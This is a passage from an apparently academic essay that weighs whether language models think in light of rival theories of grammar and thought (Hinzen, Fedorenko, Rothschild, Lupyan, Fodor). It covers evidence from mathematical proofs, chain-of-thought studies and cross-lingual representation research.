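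The models were still less accurate at naming people than at writing formulas, and the gap widened for longer phrases. The gap was much smaller in models trained to reason step by step. DeepSeek's reasoning version of a Qwen model answered 89.1% of the longest questions correctly across both tasks, compared with 76.9% for the ordinary version. None of these models was among the strongest by late 2026, so their errors are a poor guide to what current models can do.

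Evelo and colleagues suggest using pictures in future versions, so that a model would have to find a person in an image. In the present version, a reader who correctly follows the structure of the phrase arrives at another name in the prompt. Connecting that name with a person would be a further step, which is impossible here because Amber and Felicia don't exist.

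## What follows for language models if grammar and thought are one system, or two?

A language model can work out who the friend of Amber's parent is, even when Amber is fictional. Whether the model is thinking when it does this depends partly on what thinking requires. Its command of grammar matters a great deal to that question if Hinzen is right that grammar organises propositional thought, but very little if Fedorenko and colleagues are right that language and thought are separate.

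### If grammar organises thought

Someone who accepts Hinzen's thesis could argue that models think, because they have mastered grammar:

1. A system that has mastered grammar has what propositional thought requires.
2. Leading language models have mastered grammar.
3. So they have what propositional thought requires.

But the same person could argue that models don't think, because they have no deictic frame:

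1. Propositional thought requires grammar.
2. Grammar requires a deictic frame, in which a speaker refers to something for a hearer at a certain time and place.
3. Language models have no deictic frame.
4. So they have patterns of words but not grammar, and they don't have propositional thoughts.

The two arguments differ on whether models have mastered grammar. The argument from mastery rests on the assumption that a system has grammar if it handles sentence structure correctly. In the argument from the deictic frame, that structure is grammar only when a speaker uses it to refer to things in a situation.

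Neither argument is Hinzen's. He wrote in 2014 that he did not object to people applying the word "thought" to computers, because he was explaining only how human thought differs from other kinds. But he also wrote that to think grammatically is to place one's thoughts in the triangle of speaker, hearer and topic. This suggests that he would want more from a model than well-formed sentences. The premise that models lack this frame is closer to the view of Baggio and Murphy, who say that models can't identify themselves in social and physical space.

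Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* gives some support to this premise. He calls models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, "agent smoothies" because they blend text by millions of people with different perspectives. Such a model may reply angrily to an insult, but if the user deletes the insult, no trace of the anger remains. If the user keeps telling it that it is wrong, it may alternate between contradictory opinions. Buckner thinks that later additions, such as hidden instructions from the developer, have probably not solved the underlying problem.

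These examples show that a model may have no stable point of view, but a deictic frame may not require one. Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, cannot remember his past but can still say "I am lost". The frame depends on whether anything occupies the speaker's position at the time, and it is unclear what that would be for a chatbot.

The argument from the deictic frame also creates a problem for Hinzen. If a model could handle every structure in English and failed to think only because it had no place in the world, then having a place in the world would explain as much about thought as grammatical structure does. Hinzen could answer that thought needs both, but "grammar" would then mean much more than it does to most linguists.

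The argument from mastery has a different gap, because Hinzen's equation for reference includes concepts as well as grammar. He presumes that concepts ultimately depend on perception and movement, so a text-only model might have the grammar of *this dog* without the concept DOG. But he also compares knowledge of word meanings to a network of associations, and a model could learn many of those associations from text.

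Bolhuis and colleagues would reject the argument from mastery for another reason. They deny that models have learned human syntax at all, with or without a deictic frame. But there is good evidence that models track some grammatical structure internally.

### If language and thought are separate

On the view that language and thought are separate, the reasoning is simpler:

1. Using language well and thinking well are separate abilities.
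2. So a system could have one without the other.
3. So fluent text does not show that a system can think, and researchers have to test its reasoning separately.

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) gives the example of an imaginary system that is asked why different US states have different birds as mascots and replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but it doesn't answer the question.

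This argument is right about fluency, but text can still be evidence of reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues would presumably accept a student's written proof as evidence that the student can reason. A proof from a student or a model should be judged by whether it is valid, not by how fluently it is written.

Even if grammar and reasoning are separate systems, a model may still learn to reason from language. Lupyan and colleagues point out that the parts of a model that make verbs agree with their subjects may be quite different from those it uses to diagnose patients. Yet the model may have learned to diagnose patients mainly by reading. Two abilities can work separately even though one developed through the other, as some researchers think happens in children.

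### Does language make general reasoning possible?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett speculated in 1996 that language might transform a mind completely. Of minds with and without language, he wrote that perhaps "calling them both minds is a mistake". Rothschild thinks that AI companies have, in effect, run a very expensive test of this idea, and that the results support it:

1. AI systems trained on large amounts of language can draw sensible conclusions about many subjects, including physical objects, numbers and people's aims.
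2. AI systems trained without language can't.
3. The best explanation is that language makes this kind of reasoning much easier to compute.
4. So language may do something similar for people.

To illustrate the first premise, Rothschild asked ChatGPT in 2024 what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It answered that the roll would probably move towards the lower side and might fall off. For the second, he points to systems that play video games, which need hundreds of hours of practice at each game, while people can use what they know about the world to find a reasonable strategy quickly.

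His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The sentence *your bicycle has been stolen* takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second, low-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, or 60,000 times as many. The video also shows what the thief looked like and how the lock broke, and a system that learned from it would have to discover which details were important. A text also has far fewer possible next words than a video has possible next frames.

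Rothschild gives examples of systems that would prove him wrong. One has never learned from language but can continue videos in ways that show a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's goals. Another learns new games as fast as people do. In a note from May 2026, he mentions newer systems that learn from video, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, but doubts that they significantly change his argument.

The weak point is the third premise, because text is both a compact code and a record of what people have already worked out. A model trained on text can learn from centuries of people's conclusions about physics, medicine and human behaviour, which a model trained on video has to reach for itself. Rothschild acknowledges that models don't learn language separately from the information in it, and adds that children don't either. But if the information makes the difference, language may matter mainly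 because it passes on knowledge, as Fedorenko and colleagues believe.

Rothschild is also cautious about what language does for people. Infants and animals can recognise objects, agents and causes without language, and children learn from far fewer words than models do. He therefore concludes only that language makes some reasoning easier, not that reasoning requires it. This claim is much weaker than Hinzen's, and it gives grammar no special role. A good vocabulary could account for much of the compression Rothschild describes, whereas Hinzen thinks vocabulary alone can't produce a thought that is true or false.

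Buckner instead takes the same successes to suggest that language was not essential for many other faculties, because models can do many things with language although they lack lasting memories, stable goals and a body. But this seems to show only that using language doesn't require a lasting memory, for example, and not whether memory requires language. Animals are better evidence on that question, since many of them have good memories and no language.

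Buckner's positive proposal is more useful. He suggests treating a language model as one component of a larger system, where it would serve as inner speech. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children who talk to themselves are learning to direct their own attention and actions. A child learning to tie shoelaces, for example, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the steps. On Buckner's proposal, language would help other abilities work together, but not all thinking would take place in language.

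### Language as a compressed model of the world

Lupyan and colleagues go further than Rothschild in explaining what a model learns from text. Predicting that *morning* often follows *good* takes little knowledge. But people also write about recipes, feelings and scientific findings, and to predict such text well, a model has to learn something about what led people to write it. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that language gives any sufficiently powerful learner a compressed model of the world as people see it.

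Much of the compression comes from vocabulary. Very few people could invent words for exact numbers, but nearly everyone can learn them. People who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count. Once a community has a useful concept, new learners can pick it up from the language instead of having to discover it themselves.

Lupyan and colleagues support this with experiments on people. Categories are easier to learn when they have names, and hearing a word can help people see an otherwise invisible object. Some people with aphasia have difficulty seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Lupyan and colleagues argue that the concepts people learn from language help them form better internal models, even when the language areas of the brain are not active. They do not infer that people think or see in words.

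These experiments are good evidence that language helps with some tasks, but not that it is necessary for reasoning. S.A. and G.S. could still find number rules despite severe aphasia. Lupyan and colleagues could reply that both men had already learned from language for decades. That is reasonable, but if we accept it, the men's success isn't evidence against the theory, and their difficulties are at most weak evidence for it.

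In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Barenholtz interprets language models in nearly the opposite way. He argues that they can continue a text coherently without any connection to external reality, and that human language also has a structure that lets it generate its own continuation without having to map the world.

Barenholtz is right that coherence alone doesn't require a model of the world, since a fantasy novel can be coherent. But people also use language models for advice about real things. If someone can mend a bicycle by following a model's instructions, the text it learned from must have preserved something about how bicycles work. This partly supports Lupyan and colleagues, but a model of what people have written about the world will also contain their mistakes, and it may be poor on subjects they rarely mention.

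Nobody has yet isolated the effect of language. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks without language could acquire the kinds of intelligence found in animals but would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other people's thoughts. The success of language models does not confirm this prediction.

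### What do mathematical proofs show?

Rothschild wrote in 2024 that models had notable limitations in logic, mathematics and long arguments. Models have improved since then. Millière and Buckner report that leading models are increasingly good at advanced math competition problems, which require a valid step-by-step proof. They also cite studies in which models matched people on logic problems and analogies.

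But Millière and Buckner also describe striking failures. Models that solved advanced problems could still go wrong on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Critics take such errors as a sign that models memorise common patterns instead of following rules. The cited studies of these errors date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often the newest models make them.

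A model can't solve a new problem by repeating a stored answer, and an invalid step spoils a proof however convincing it sounds. Correct proofs for new problems are therefore good evidence that a model can do some of what people do by reasoning. Whether the model itself reasons still depends on what the word means. Millière and Buckner describe several standards, and a correct proof is better evidence for some of them than for others:

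| What reasoning might require | What a new, correct proof shows |
|---|---|
| Using general procedures and not just memorised responses | Good evidence that the system does this, especially if it also succeeds on altered versions of the problem |
| Applying logical rules to sentence-like inner states | Little by itself, because the proof doesn't reveal the form of those states |
| Taking one's premises to justify one's conclusion | Little by itself, because a system might produce valid steps without regarding them as reasons |

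*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what language models compute. It describes a model roughly as a procedure that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. This description may be accurate, but it doesn't rule out reasoning. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from a model's training on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. We could also describe a mathematician's brain as cells that make other cells fire, even when the mathematician is reasoning.

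A language model's success at mathematics doesn't show that the ability came from text. Developers of leading models also reward them for correct answers and working programs, and we can't tell from a correct proof how much of the ability came from text and how much from this later training.

Mathematics is also a poor test of Hinzen's thesis. A theorem is true no matter who states it, or where or when. A system with no deictic frame might therefore do well in mathematics and still lack thoughts that involve *I*, *here* or *now*. But a theorem is also a proposition, so anyone who says that models have no propositional thoughts has to explain what a model is doing when it proves one. They could say that it manipulates symbols that only people understand as propositions, but this is Searle's objection and doesn't depend on Hinzen's claims about grammar.

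The results fit more easily with a separation between language and thought. Varley's patients could calculate although they couldn't understand simple sentences, so it would not be surprising if mathematical ability in models also depended on more than language. But the results don't show this, because the models that do the mathematics are also excellent at language.

### Do models think in words?

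Many leading models write out a series of steps before answering, which their developers call a chain of thought. This looks like thinking in language, and Lupyan and colleagues compare it to inner speech. Writing out the steps helps with many tasks and lets a model solve problems that need more consecutive steps than it could carry out in one pass through its network.

But the written steps may not be the reasoning that leads to the answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. The extra text may sometimes help by giving the network more computation, whatever the words mean.

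Even without a chain of thought, a model computes with vectors and then turns the results into words. Some researchers want models to rely less on individual words. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) introduces Thought Gestalt, a model that represents text both as tokens and as "thoughts", one for each sentence. The aim is a more lasting representation of the situation a text describes, one that depends less on word order.

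The design uses the end of a sentence as an approximate sign that a thought has ended, though the paper acknowledges that the two don't always match. This division fits Hinzen's view that a proposition takes its complete form in a whole sentence. But the researchers chose the division themselves, so the model can't be evidence that thoughts come in sentences. Success at reasoning in vectors wouldn't show that thought is independent of language either, because the model learned its vectors from text, and because grammar, as Hinzen and Chomsky understand it, doesn't consist of spoken or written words.

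### One code for several languages

It would be hard to say that a model had a language of thought separate from English and French if it computed in whichever of the two it was reading. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic translated simple sentences into several languages and traced which internal features its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to process each version. The features overlapped, and Anthropic concluded that Claude sometimes thinks in a space shared between languages, which it called "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" The programmer Willison (2025) notes that one prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, the connected features that lead from a prompt to an answer.

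Later research shows that this sharing depends on training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compared how models represent English sentences and their Mandarin translations. The researchers calculated how much of each sentence's representation belonged to each of a set of concepts, then added up the overlap:

Shared mass = Σ min(p_English, p_Mandarin)

Suppose an English sentence is 60% concept A and 40% concept B, while its translation is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. The two sentences have 50% in common through A and 20% through B, so their shared mass is 0.7. Unrelated sentences may also share mass, so the researchers compared each result with the shared mass of randomly paired sentences.

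In GPT-2, translations overlapped barely more than random pairs. The overlap was greater in Llama and Qwen models, which were trained on several languages. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that all models converge on the same representation of reality. But GPT-2 is a weak test of that idea, because it was trained mostly on English and we wouldn't expect it to handle Mandarin well. The results do suggest that a shared code in models is learned, whereas Fodor's Mentalese is supposed to be innate.

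What models share across languages is less clear. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites evidence that some grammatical features are common to several languages, while models process words and meanings in ways more specific to each language. This would be consistent with Hinzen's view that the principles of grammar are universal. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report of shared concepts, and the difference may come from the models or the methods. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) examined 28 pairs of languages in three models and found that the models represent differences between languages in largely separate ways, but that similar languages remain connected.

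People's brains also seem to represent meaning in a way that is partly independent of language. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), native speakers of English, Chinese and French listened to the same story in their own languages. The researchers used language models to predict brain activity in speakers of one language, and the method also worked for speakers of the others. The paper suggests that the shared meaning comes from people's interactions with one another and from living in the same world. If so, neither people nor models need an innate language of thought to represent meaning in a common way.

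### Is the shared code a language of thought?

A shared code that represents *the dog chased the cat* and its French translation in the same way may not be a language. A drawing of the scene would also be the same for English and French speakers. A language of thought needs separate parts that can change places, so that *dog* makes the same contribution whether the dog chases the cat or the cat chases the dog. It also needs operations that depend on how the parts are combined.

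*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that a model without sentence-like representations couldn't think by making inferences, at least on one theory of inference. It cites research suggesting that transformers don't use variable binding, or keeping track of what a symbol currently stands for. If a program sets *x* to 5 and then sets *y* to *x*, a system with variable binding can work out that *y* is 5 and use the same procedure for any other names and numbers.

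Other studies have found variable binding in transformers. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned to follow chains of variables in simple programs. It first used rough shortcuts but later developed a general procedure that didn't depend on particular names or values. Researchers have also found that some ordinary language models attach a kind of label to each person or thing in a text and to its properties, which helps them track which properties belong to which person or thing. These studies show that transformers can learn this part of a language of thought, but not that large models use it whenever they reason.

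The evidence about logic is similarly mixed. Language models can develop a general mechanism for syllogisms, but other parts of the network may override it when a valid conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. People have this problem too, and are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. So these mistakes don't prove that a model has no logical rules.

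Systematic behaviour also does not prove that a model has mental sentences. *Explainability Through Systematicity* distinguishes the systematicity of thinking from the systematicity of what is thought. Fodor's argument about John loving Mary concerned which thoughts a person can have. But the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John are also related in content, regardless of who thinks them. A model might learn from text to respect such relations without storing anything like a sentence for each thought.

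Rothschild argues that language models have refuted one of Fodor's claims, because they learned to reason with natural language without first having a language of thought. Fodor could reply that adjusting a network's weights isn't learning in his sense, since the network doesn't form hypotheses and test them. But then children might not have to learn that way either, and his argument for an innate Mentalese would be much weaker.

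A model might still acquire a language of thought during training. This would be an inner code with parts that recombine, common to English and French but different from the words of either. It would resemble Fodor's Mentalese, except that the model would have learned it. It would also resemble the inner grammar that Dupre describes in defence of Hinzen's view. That grammar is the same for speakers of different languages and separate from how they pronounce their words. Whether the model had one system or two would depend on whether it used the same code to build sentences and to reason, so finding the code would not be enough to tell.
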